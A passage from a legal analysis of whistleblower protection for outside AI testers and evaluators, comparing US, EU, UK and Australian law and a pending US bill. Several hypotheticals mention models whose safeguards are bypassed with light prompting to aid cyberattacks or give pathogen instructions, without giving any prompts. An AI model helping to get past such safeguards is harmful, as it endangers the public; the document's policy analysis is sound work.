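A freelancer who counts as an employee can still lose a retaliation case if she reports something the law does not cover, or reports to someone the law does not list. Outside testers have also usually agreed to keep what they see confidential, and a developer may sue them if they break that agreement.

### Lawbreaking and danger

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects only reports of lawbreaking, and because so few rules cover AI, a tester may not know whether what she found is illegal.

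Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, illustrate the problem with an imagined company. A safety test at the company shows that a new model, with a little prompting to get past its safeguards, can carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think users can easily get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal, though a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster.

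California has since passed SB 53, but its ban on misleading statements might not settle their case, because the damage is far below the law's billion-dollar threshold. A whistleblower would have to argue that the failing infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

The federal contractor laws and the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois avoid this difficulty by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same phrase for government employees, and a long dispute under that act shows what the phrase means.

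### How specific a danger must be

In November 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force was short of money and officers. Her superiors put her on leave within days of the article and removed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, upheld the removal. It held that she had only disagreed with a policy on which reasonable people could differ.

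The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), because a person who criticises a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it. To judge whether a danger is substantial and specific, the court considers how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. In examples the court took from a 1978 Senate report, the law would not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency did too little for the environment, but it would protect a nuclear regulator's engineer who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate.

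Two years later the same court, the Federal Circuit, applied the test in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Chambers had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement, which identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened, but not her remark in the same interview that she had asked for $8 million more. In January 2011, six and a half years after Chambers was removed from her job, the Merit Systems Protection Board cancelled the removal in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011).

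An earlier case that the court cited in 2010 resembles model testing. A designer of body armour for soldiers warned the army that real anti-personnel mines were much more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. The Board held that the law protected his warning. An AI tester might similarly find that a developer checked its safeguards only against amateurs, and that a moderately skilled attacker can get past them.

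Warnings about catastrophic risks from advanced AI often fit the test badly, because many concern a small chance of an enormous disaster. The Federal Circuit considered likelihood and timing in deciding whether a danger is specific, and severity in deciding whether it is substantial. A danger must be both, so enormous harm may not make up for a remote chance of it. A tester who reports that a model might one day escape human control would probably fail the test. Her report would be much more likely to pass if it said that the released version gave correct and complete instructions for a named pathogen in eight attempts out of ten. The developer could reply that nobody will be hurt unless someone who wants to kill people also has a laboratory, but the danger to the soldiers also depended on someone else's actions, since an enemy had to lay mines.

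State courts do not have to follow *Chambers* when they interpret their own laws, though they may borrow from it. Bullock and Arnold expect that similar wording in the AI whistleblower bill before Congress would probably exclude fears of highly speculative harms.

### When finding problems is the job

If a developer drops a red-teamer after she files an alarming report, it may argue that she was doing the job it paid her for, not blowing the whistle. Lawyers call reports made as part of a job duty speech. The argument has some merit, since a tester who files two hundred findings a month could otherwise claim retaliation whenever a contract ended. But if courts accepted it fully, people hired to look for danger would have the least protection when they found it. Ganz and Koch warn that protection for duty speech varies by state.

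Several important laws reject the argument:

- **California.** Section 1102.5 expressly covers duty speech, and many of the state's courts had protected it even before the legislature added the wording, according to Advocate's *This is not a race*.
- **New York.** Section 740 applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties".
- **New Jersey.** In *Lippman v. Ethicon* (2015), a doctor whose job included judging the safety of medical devices said his employer had fired him for urging recalls. The state's Supreme Court held that "watchdog" employees have the same protection as anyone else.
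- **Sarbanes-Oxley.** The Department of Labor's review board held in *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010) that the act can protect reports an employee makes as part of her duties.

Some laws give less protection, or none, to people who report problems as part of their job. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Under the False Claims Act, several appeals courts have required compliance staff to show that they went beyond their usual reporting, for instance by warning explicitly of fraud on the government. Congress has protected disclosures that federal employees make as part of their duties since 2012, but it set a somewhat heavier burden of proof for those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing.

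SB 53's ban on retaliation lacks section 1102.5's language on job duties, so a developer could argue that the legislature left it out on purpose and that reports made as part of an employee's job are unprotected. That argument looks weak, because SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law only when they come from employees who work on serious AI risks. Almost all such reports would grow out of the employee's job, so excluding them would leave the law little to protect.

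The argument matters most to a tester who has sent her findings only to the developer. If she also writes to an attorney general, the developer can hardly claim that doing so was part of her assignment.

Section 1102.5 can protect a disclosure even if the recipient already knew the information. The California Supreme Court held this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), where a bartender had complained to a nightclub's owner that he had not paid her. The ruling helps testers, because the developer usually has the results before anyone else does and might otherwise argue that a tester who reported them disclosed nothing.

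### Who has promised secrecy

An access agreement usually binds the evaluation organisation, which then binds its own staff through their employment contracts. Some developers may also ask each tester to sign. The developer generally cannot sue a tester for breach of contract if she has not signed anything with it, but it can sue her organisation, which may then dismiss her or sue her.

Confidentiality can cover the existence of a test as well as its results. At METR, only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model may know who developed it and when the evaluation takes place, and only they can see what the model writes. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that even saying they don't have access to a model can reveal something, and that they could leak inside knowledge by betting on public prediction markets. They may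 use public information to make specific points about a company, such as that its safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, but may not make sweeping judgements about it.

METR's published account of its policy is about preventing leaks and does not mention reports to officials, though the full policy may. The precautions it describes would make it difficult to report anonymously. If only three researchers know that "playful-panda", METR's example of a codename, failed a test, a developer that learns of a tip about the failure can narrow the source to those three.

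Some published terms cover review before publication. For example, Anthropic could redact METR's review, and OpenAI could ask Transluce for redactions. A right to redact a public report does not by itself stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator. But Ganz and Koch warn in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that NDAs can bar evaluation organisations from taking a concern to the developer's board, a regulator or the public. It is unclear how many access agreements do this.

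A developer that sues for breach of contract can ask for compensation and for a court order against further disclosure. The developer might struggle to prove that a confidential report to an official cost it much, but a small nonprofit could still run out of money defending itself.

The developer could also sue over trade secrets, even if the tester never signed anything. A trade secret is information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and is valuable because it is secret. Details of how a model works would often qualify, and an embarrassing test result might. Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors must show that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. A tester who warns a regulator is unlikely to meet both conditions.

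### An auditor's employee in court

These claims came together in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. The defendant, Michael Pircio, was in much the same position as a researcher at an evaluation organisation. He worked for Clearsulting, a firm that provided outside audit services to the energy company FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy had made Clearsulting promise to protect its information, and Clearsulting's employees had made similar promises to Clearsulting.

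In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. According to FirstEnergy and Clearsulting, Pircio downloaded 57 confidential FirstEnergy files after Clearsulting dismissed him on 30 July. He gave files to his lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both companies sued him.

The judge dismissed the trade secret claims because federal law gave Pircio immunity. The companies said he might have had other motives, but they did not allege he had shown the files to anyone except his lawyer and, through the lawyer, the government. The judge thought that was enough for immunity, even if Pircio's motives were not entirely pure. The companies also said he had exceeded the limits of his access, but their federal hacking claim failed because he had used access he already had.

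Clearsulting's contract claim survived only in part. Pircio's employment contract repeated the federal immunity, so the firm could not use the contract to punish a disclosure the immunity covered. The judge left the remaining state-law claims undecided, and the companies could bring them again in an Ohio court.

The decision is encouraging for testers, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. A tester whose contract does not mention the immunity would have a weaker defense against a contract claim. Foley & Lardner's *Putting the Uniformity Back in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act* reports that the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court above this judge, has ruled that companies can still use contract claims to protect trade secrets.

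### What a contract cannot forbid

The immunity that protected Pircio is in section 1833(b) of title 18, part of the chapter that opens with the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* offence. Under it, an individual is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets these conditions:

1. She tells a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or a lawyer.
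2. She does so in confidence.
3. Her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The statute grants immunity to "an individual", not "an employee", so it covers freelancers, evaluators' staff and people with no contract at all. The statute also requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. If a developer leaves this notice out of a freelancer's contract and later sues her over trade secrets, it cannot recover its legal costs or punitive damages from her.

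The immunity has serious gaps for AI testing. It does not cover a report of danger without a suspected violation of law, and it probably does not cover an evaluation organisation, because an organisation is not an individual. It also does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so a tester who disclosed an American developer's trade secret to the UK's AI Security Institute could not rely on it.

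SEC Rule 21F-17 limits contracts more directly. Under the rule (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*), "no person" may impede an individual from contacting Commission staff about a possible securities violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. The Commission has also applied it outside employment. A National Law Review article describes a settlement with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their own clients, though its author questioned whether the Commission's power extends that far.

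The rule has already figured in a dispute over AI companies' contracts. In July 2024 lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Commission to investigate OpenAI. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged faults in the company's employment agreements:

- The ban on disparaging OpenAI made no exception for reports to the Commission.
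- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements required secrecy about their own terms.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

These allegations come from lawyers acting for one side. LawAI notes that OpenAI had already apologised for its exit paperwork and promised to remove the disputed terms from future contracts. The consent requirement matters most for outside testers, because an access agreement that forbids any disclosure without the developer's approval has the same effect unless it makes an exception.

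Penalties under the rule can be small. In the first case over a confidentiality agreement, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. The rule covers only securities violations, so a tester would have to connect the danger to something the developer told investors.

California's SB 53 goes further for the people it covers. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Evaluators' staff are probably not covered employees, but Section 1102.5 bars an evaluation organisation in California from adopting any policy, including a confidentiality policy, that stops its staff from reporting lawbreaking to an agency.

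Even if no statute applies, a judge may refuse to enforce an agreement that harms the public. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying* (1972), the owners of an oil well had hired a surveying firm that promised to keep its results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under neighbouring land, and the firm told the neighbours. When the owners sued, a federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise. The case is a good analogy for evaluators because the surveyors were outside experts who found a client's wrongdoing through their work. But the owners were taking other people's oil, and a court might be less willing to excuse an evaluator who discloses a danger when the client has broken no law.

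Courts are also less sympathetic to people who take too much material. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud on the government had copied about eleven gigabytes of her employer's files. The federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld the company's contract claim because she had copied the files indiscriminately.

LawAI points out that even an unenforceable NDA can deter people from speaking, since few can predict how a judge will rule. A tester who would probably win after two years of litigation may reasonably decide to say nothing.

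### Why some secrecy is worth keeping

Prompts that get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent are dangerous, as are the model's answers. A tester who published them as evidence could cause the harm she feared. Labenz kept his spear-phishing prompt private partly for this reason. LawAI also worries that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away someone who knew them.

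Secrecy also helps evaluators get access. Anthropic would probably have been less willing to show METR the unpublished parts of its risk reports if it had thought METR might publish them.

These are good reasons to restrict publication, but much weaker reasons to forbid a confidential report to an official. LawAI suggests protecting only reports made to a designated government office that can handle secrets securely, which would address much of the concern. Some developers might still show evaluators less if any finding could reach a regulator, and nobody seems to have measured how many would. But if an evaluator is forbidden to report what a developer hides, its presence makes the developer's safety claims look better checked than they are.

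### Choosing whom to tell

The table lists recipients in order, from lowest to highest, of the risk that a developer could successfully sue an individual tester for disclosing information to them. The ranking applies if the tester discloses no more than she needs to and reports in confidence, except to the press.

| Recipient | Risk if she reports lawbreaking | Risk if she reports only a danger | Main drawback |
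|---|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Very low | Low | A lawyer can advise her but cannot make the developer act |
| The developer's board | Low | Low | The developer may simply drop her |
| A regulator or attorney general | Low | Moderate | Officials may lack the expertise to judge the report |
| A member of Congress | Low to moderate | Moderate | The information may reach the press |
| The press | High | High | She loses control of dangerous details |

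A tester has good reason to talk to a lawyer first, because section 1833(b) names lawyers and because lawyers must keep clients' confidences. Asking a lawyer whether something is illegal would often count as investigating a suspected violation, even if the lawyer concludes that it is legal.

A tester who goes to the developer's directors seldom reveals the company's secrets to outsiders, since the directors run the company, but an access agreement might restrict whom the tester may contact. Retaliation is the greater risk. Labenz went to a director and lost his place on the project, and no statute clearly protected him.

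A regulator is the safest outside recipient for a report of lawbreaking, but protection depends on the agency. Rule 21F-17 protects contact only with the SEC, while SB 53 covers reports to California's Attorney General and federal authorities.

Members of Congress probably count as federal officials under section 1833(b), and Sarbanes-Oxley lists them as recipients. They can also put pressure on a company. In August 2024, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for the number of employees who had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. But congressional offices do not always keep material confidential. The *Washington Post* first obtained the OpenAI complaint from a congressional source, and Grassley's office gave the Associated Press a copy of the accompanying letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's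 non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers may have welcomed the publicity, but a tester with details of a weapon would not want them made public.

Going to the press is the riskiest choice because neither section 1833(b) nor most whistleblower laws for private employees protect disclosures to journalists. In their guide, Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States, which they say would be unprecedented there. This is an overstatement, since Chambers won protection for a remark to a newspaper. But she was a federal employee, and Congress has given private employees much less protection.

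### What the biologist should do

Suppose the biologist in the invented example, whose result the developer left out of its safety report, works in California. She did not sign the access agreement herself, but her employment contract probably requires her to comply with it.

She should start with her own managers and a lawyer. The managers may be able to reach the developer's board. Section 1102.5 also covers a report to someone with authority over her if she has reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The lawyer will want to know which version of the model she tested, whether its safeguards were on, and what the developer claims in its report about its biology tests.

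If that report gives the impression that the model gave no serious help in any test, she can tell California's Attorney General that it may be a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Section 1833(b) should then protect her from a trade secret claim. She should give the date and outcome of the test and point to the passage she thinks is misleading. The Attorney General can see that a result is missing without reading the model's instructions for making the weapon.

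If the developer is a public company, she could also go to the SEC, arguing that the omission misled investors. Rule 21F-17 would bar the developer from threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop her from talking to SEC staff. The developer might also break the rule by warning that it would end her organisation's access if she spoke to them, though only the SEC could act on the violation.

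Reporting a danger without alleging a violation of law would be much riskier. Section 1833(b) would not apply, so her protection would depend on a judge putting public safety above the contract. She would also have to show that the danger was specific. It helps her that the model is already public, but if she tested it without its safeguards, she cannot say how much it would help a real attacker.

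Her organisation faces more legal risk than she does, because it signed the access agreement and has no clear immunity. The developer could sue it for breach over what she told the Attorney General. It could have avoided much of this risk by negotiating an exception for reports to officials before she began testing.

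## How the EU, the United Kingdom and Australia protect people who are not employees

If the biologist in the invented example worked in Berlin and the developer ended the access agreement because she reported that it had broken the law, she would have a good claim against it, and her organisation probably would too. European Union law protects people who learn of breaches through their work, whoever pays them, and Australian law is about as broad. British law is closer to American law, since it mostly protects people only from retaliation by whoever they work for.

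### Whom the EU Directive protects

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. Article 4 covers people who learned of a breach "in a work-related context", including at least employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The protection continues after the work ends, and it also covers people who learn of a breach while negotiating a contract they never sign.

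This list clearly includes freelancers (position A), vendors' staff (B) and employees of a paid evaluation organisation (C), which is a contractor. An organisation that tests for free is less clearly a "supplier". But the list is only a minimum, and Article 5 covers breaches in any organisation with which a person is in contact through her work. The biologist's relationship with the developer fits that description well. Labenz might have counted as a volunteer.

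Article 4 also protects legal entities that a whistleblower owns or works for. If a developer cuts off an evaluation organisation because one of its researchers went to a regulator, the organisation can seek compensation itself, but its claim is less secure than the researcher's. Only a human being can be a whistleblower under the Directive, so the organisation has no protection unless an individual makes the report. It may also have to prove the developer's motive, because the rule that eases the burden of proof mentions only harm to the person who reported.

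### Retaliation and proof under the Directive

Article 19 lists forms of retaliation that could affect outside testers, including early termination of a contract for goods or services, loss of business and damage to a person's reputation. It doesn't mention withdrawing access to a model, but the list only gives examples, and Article 5 defines retaliation as any direct or indirect act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and causes unjustified harm.

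The list also includes blacklisting that results from a formal or informal agreement across an industry. A developer that decides on its own never to invite a tester back has not blacklisted her in this sense, though she could still claim for the lost business.

A European whistleblower has less to prove than an American one. She must show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and whoever caused the harm must prove "duly justified grounds" for it. Under the American contributing-factor test, she would first need evidence linking the report to the harm. A developer that cited security or cost as its reason for withdrawing access would have to prove that reason. The presumption does little for a tester whose project ended on schedule, since she might struggle to show that she had suffered any harm.

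### Confidentiality and going public

Under Article 21, a whistleblower who follows the Directive's rules does not violate any restriction on disclosure and cannot be held liable for the report, provided she has reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The article covers trade secrets, copyright and defamation, so it is much broader than section 1833(b), the American trade secret immunity. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Article 24 prevents any contract from waiving these rights.

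The same article bars lawsuits over a report against "persons referred to in Article 4". An evaluation organisation could argue that this phrase includes connected entities, and that a developer therefore cannot sue the organisation for breaching an access agreement when one of its researchers talks to a regulator.

Article 15 even protects people who go public, in any of these circumstances:

- The whistleblower reported to an authority, and it took no appropriate action within three months (six in justified cases).
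- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

The second condition fits catastrophic risks well, but the necessity test still applies. A tester could probably publish the fact that a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but not the explanation itself.

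All of this applies only to reports about breaches of EU law. A breach can include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording, and a report can concern a breach that has not happened yet but is "very likely" to. The Directive does not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach, although member states can choose to protect them.

European human rights law may fill part of that gap. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist confidential tax documents belonging to the firm's clients. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his freedom of expression. Although the tax arrangements were legal, the court held that the public may have an interest in lawful conduct that is open to criticism. Like an evaluator, Halet had learned other companies'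 secrets by working for an outside firm. But his case concerned a criminal conviction, not a lost contract, and he waited almost six years for the ruling.

### How the Directive applies to AI

The EU's AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, in a provision that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces. This does much to solve the problem of dangers that break no rule, because the Act regulates some of those dangers. Developers of the most capable general models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties apply to a Californian company that offers its model in the EU. A tester who finds that a released model gives serious help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards can reasonably suspect a breach.

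She would find it harder to get protection for reporting on a model that the developer uses only internally, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market. Embedded evaluators, such as Transluce's staff at OpenAI, may see such internal models.

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had warned that until then the law would not protect people who broke non-disclosure agreements to report breaches of the AI Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Someone who reported earlier may still be protected. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) notes that some reports already qualified because they also concerned product safety, privacy or another area the Directive covered.

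The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change Article 87 or the Act's general starting date.

A remaining difficulty is that whistleblowers sue under national law. The Directive's annex lists the legislation it covers, and EU legislators have added several newer laws to it. The AI Act did not amend the annex and relies on Article 87 instead. If a country's statute has its own list that omits the AI Act, a developer could argue that the statute does not apply. Article 87 should defeat that argument, because EU regulations bind directly, but a tester might be the first person to have to argue this in court.

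The Directive's record so far is mixed. Member states had until December 2021 to implement it, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Germany, for being late. The Commission's 2024 review found weaknesses in how countries had written the rules on liability and retaliation into their law. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) reports that about 150 countries now have some legal protection for whistleblowers, but many people who expose corruption still suffer retaliation because enforcement is poor. None of this concerns AI testers, because the Directive has protected them when they report breaches of the AI Act for only four months.

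### The AI Office's reporting channel

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first in the world dedicated to AI. The channel is open to people "professionally connected" to a developer, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Commission's examples of eligible people include self-employed collaborators but not evaluators' staff, although AIWI reads the channel as open to contractors and suppliers. An evaluator with an access agreement should have little trouble showing a professional connection. The Directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities,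 so a report to the AI Office can qualify for the same protection.

Pingen wrote that the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Only three staff members receive the reports, and they cannot share anything that identifies a whistleblower without that person's consent. AIWI, which advised on the reporting channel's policies, thought the safeguards looked strong but could not verify them in practice.

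CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate tool for individuals and organisations, which an evaluation organisation can use to complain in its own name. Complaints are not anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. The tool covers AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, so the organisation would do better to complain about the product than about the model behind it.

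No figures on the use of the whistleblower channel seem to be public. The AI Office is at least better equipped than most agencies to judge a technical report. It has more than 140 staff, and most of the 40-plus in its safety unit have technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

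### Testers based in the United States

Ganz and Koch suggested that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if no American agency had comparable expertise. The AI Office's reporting channel accepts reports from abroad. But according to AIWI, the Directive protects people from retaliation only if their contracts are under EU law, so it would not cover a tester in California.

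She might lose American protection as well. Section 1833(b) does not cover reports to foreign officials, and it is unclear whether a foreign regulator counts as a government agency under California's section 1102.5. AIWI notes that she may qualify for Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protection if the developer misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that one of the main federal protections covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

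That leaves anonymity as her main defence, which is weak when few people know the result. An American tester who wants the AI Office to act would probably be wise to tell an American authority too.

### The United Kingdom's worker test

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added Britain's whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They cover "workers", a larger group than employees. Someone who is not an employee can still be a worker if she has a contract to do the work personally and the other party is not a client or customer of her own business.

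This last condition can exclude a freelance red-teamer. If she runs her own testing business and works for four developers, they are her clients, and the law does not stop any of them from retaliating against her. A university biologist who occasionally tests for one developer, on its terms, might be a worker. In *Clyde & Co v. Bates van Winkelhof* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a partner in a law firm was a worker, partly because she could not offer her services to anyone else. The definition of a worker therefore tends to favour testers who depend on a single company. Unpaid testers usually fall outside it because they have no contract to work.

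The law can also treat a developer as the employer of agency staff, such as a tester supplied by a vendor, if the developer substantially determines the terms of their work. In *Day v. Health Education England* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that a person can have two employers in this way. This could protect a rater in a developer's office, but probably not an evaluation organisation's researcher, because she works for her organisation and the developer does not set her terms.

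British law is better than the Directive on what people may report. A worker can report that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken a law, provided she reasonably believes this and that the report is in the public interest. The danger may come from a company other than her employer, and it may arise abroad. The word "likely" could be an obstacle, because in *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), which concerned a predicted breach of law, an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. A tester could answer that, under the statute, people need only be likely to be in danger, not likely to be hurt. Releasing a model that helps with weapons arguably endangers people immediately, however small the chance of an attack.

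A worker may report to her employer, to another company that she reasonably believes is responsible for the problem, or to a person or body on a government list. The list includes members of Parliament and the Health and Safety Executive, but in 2025 it did not include the AI Security Institute. A worker who reported to the institute, the British body best able to check her claim, would therefore have had to meet stricter conditions, much like those for going to the press.

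The law also voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer that would stop her from making a protected report, but not a similar term in an access agreement between two organisations.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it clear that workers can report sexual harassment from April 2026, but it did not change the test for who counts as a worker, so the same people are protected as before. The government has promised to consult on a simpler system that separates workers from the genuinely self-employed. That alone would not help the self-employed, and it is unconfirmed whether ministers have gone further since. It is hard to judge how well the existing law works because many claims settle privately.

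### Australia's protection for suppliers

Since July 2019, Australia's Corporations Act has protected any individual who supplies goods or services to a company, "whether paid or unpaid", and any employee of such a supplier. This covers positions A to D. An independent evaluator that runs tests and gives the developer the results is doing something useful for the developer, and the Act does not require payment. An evaluator could use these points to answer a developer's objection that it serves the public and not the company it tests.

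The Act protects reports about misconduct or "an improper state of affairs". This expressly includes conduct that "represents a danger to the public", even if it breaks no law, and the Act doesn't require a minimum number of casualties or a particular kind of disaster. The whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion. Of all the laws discussed so far, this one best fits a tester who has found a dangerous ability that no rule forbids.

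The ban on retaliation is just as broad. It applies to anyone who harms another person because they believe or suspect that somebody made, or might make, a protected report. The victim need not be the whistleblower, and the harm can be to a business or its finances. "Person" in Australian statutes normally includes companies, so an evaluation organisation that lost its access because of a researcher's report could probably sue. Once a claimant points to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility of retaliation, the other side must prove that it did not retaliate. The Act also bars anyone from enforcing a contract against the whistleblower because of her report, but this does not protect her organisation.

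Its weaker point is who can receive a report. She can tell a lawyer, a director or senior manager of the developer, or the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises companies and markets and has no obvious means of testing an AI model. She can tell a journalist or a member of parliament only after reporting to a regulator and giving written notice. She must then wait 90 days unless she has reasonable grounds to believe there is a substantial and imminent danger to someone's health or safety.

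The Act covers foreign corporations as well as Australian ones, but an Australian court would probably require some connection with Australia before ruling against a developer in San Francisco.

Whistleblowers have rarely won under this law, despite its strong wording. The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal charity, found in *The Cost of Courage* (2023) that nobody had yet succeeded in a claim under the country's federal whistleblower laws. In *Mount v. Dover Castle Metals* (2025), a judge dismissed an executive's claim because the company had not fired him over his reports. In August 2025, ASIC won a case against the coal company TerraCom, which a court ordered to pay A$7.5 million over its treatment of a former employee who had alleged that coal test results were false. There seems to be no case yet about an unpaid supplier.

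### The six positions and the invented example

The table shows whether each law restrains the developer itself, if the tester works in the place concerned and makes a report that qualifies.

| Position | EU | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: freelancer | Yes | Only if she is a worker and not running her own business | Yes |
| B: vendor's employee | Yes | If the developer substantially determines her terms | Yes |
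| C: employee of a paid evaluation organisation | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| D: employee of an unpaid evaluation organisation | Yes | No | Probably |
| E: the organisation | Yes, if an individual connected with it reports | No | Probably, if an individual reports |
| F: researcher with public access | Only if she learned of the breach through her work | No | Only if she supplies a service, such as finding security flaws |

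Suppose the biologist works in Berlin. The gap in the developer's public safety report may not itself break the AI Act, so she should tell the AI Office that the developer may have failed to deal with a systemic risk. She does not know what the developer has told the AI Office privately, but the Directive covers reasonable suspicions and attempts to conceal a breach. The access agreement cannot stop her from reporting. If the developer then ends the agreement, a court should presume that it did so in retaliation. Even if she wins, she may have to enforce the German judgment in California.

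In London she could report the danger itself, and her organisation could not lawfully punish her for it. Her two messages to the developer might already count as protected reports. But the developer could end the access agreement without breaking British whistleblower law, and could sue her organisation if her report breached the agreement.

In Sydney, she could also report the danger by itself to ASIC or to one of the developer's directors. Her two messages probably gave her no protection, unless her contact was a senior manager or someone the developer had authorised to receive such reports. If the developer ended the agreement because of a qualifying report, she and her organisation could both claim compensation.

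## Proposals in Congress to protect outside testers, and the objections

The biologist in the invented example could probably sue the developer for ending her organisation's access if she worked in Berlin or Sydney, but probably not if she worked in California. A bill, an amendment and a discussion draft in Congress would each create federal protection specifically for people who report AI dangers. They would help freelancers a good deal but do little to stop a developer from retaliating against an evaluation organisation or its staff.

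### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced S. 1792, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025. Its counterpart in the House is H.R. 3460. The Senate bill would protect a "covered individual", a term that includes current and former employees and independent contractors. She could report any of the following, as long as she reasonably believed it was happening:

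- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

S. 1792 has no casualty threshold. The engineer in the railway example, whose estimate of 45 casualties fell below the threshold in California's SB 53, could report the danger under S. 1792 if the developer had done nothing about it.

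Gitau and colleagues, who analysed the bill for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, call the condition about the developer's response unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This somewhat overstates the whistleblower's burden, because a reasonable belief on both points would be enough.

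But the condition is especially hard for outside testers to meet, because they seldom see what a developer does with their findings. The biologist does not know whether the developer repeated her test with safeguards on. Her two unanswered messages make it more reasonable to believe that nobody dealt with the problem. A tester who went to a regulator on the day she found a danger would not yet have a failure to report. Gitau and colleagues would delete the condition, and they have a good case.

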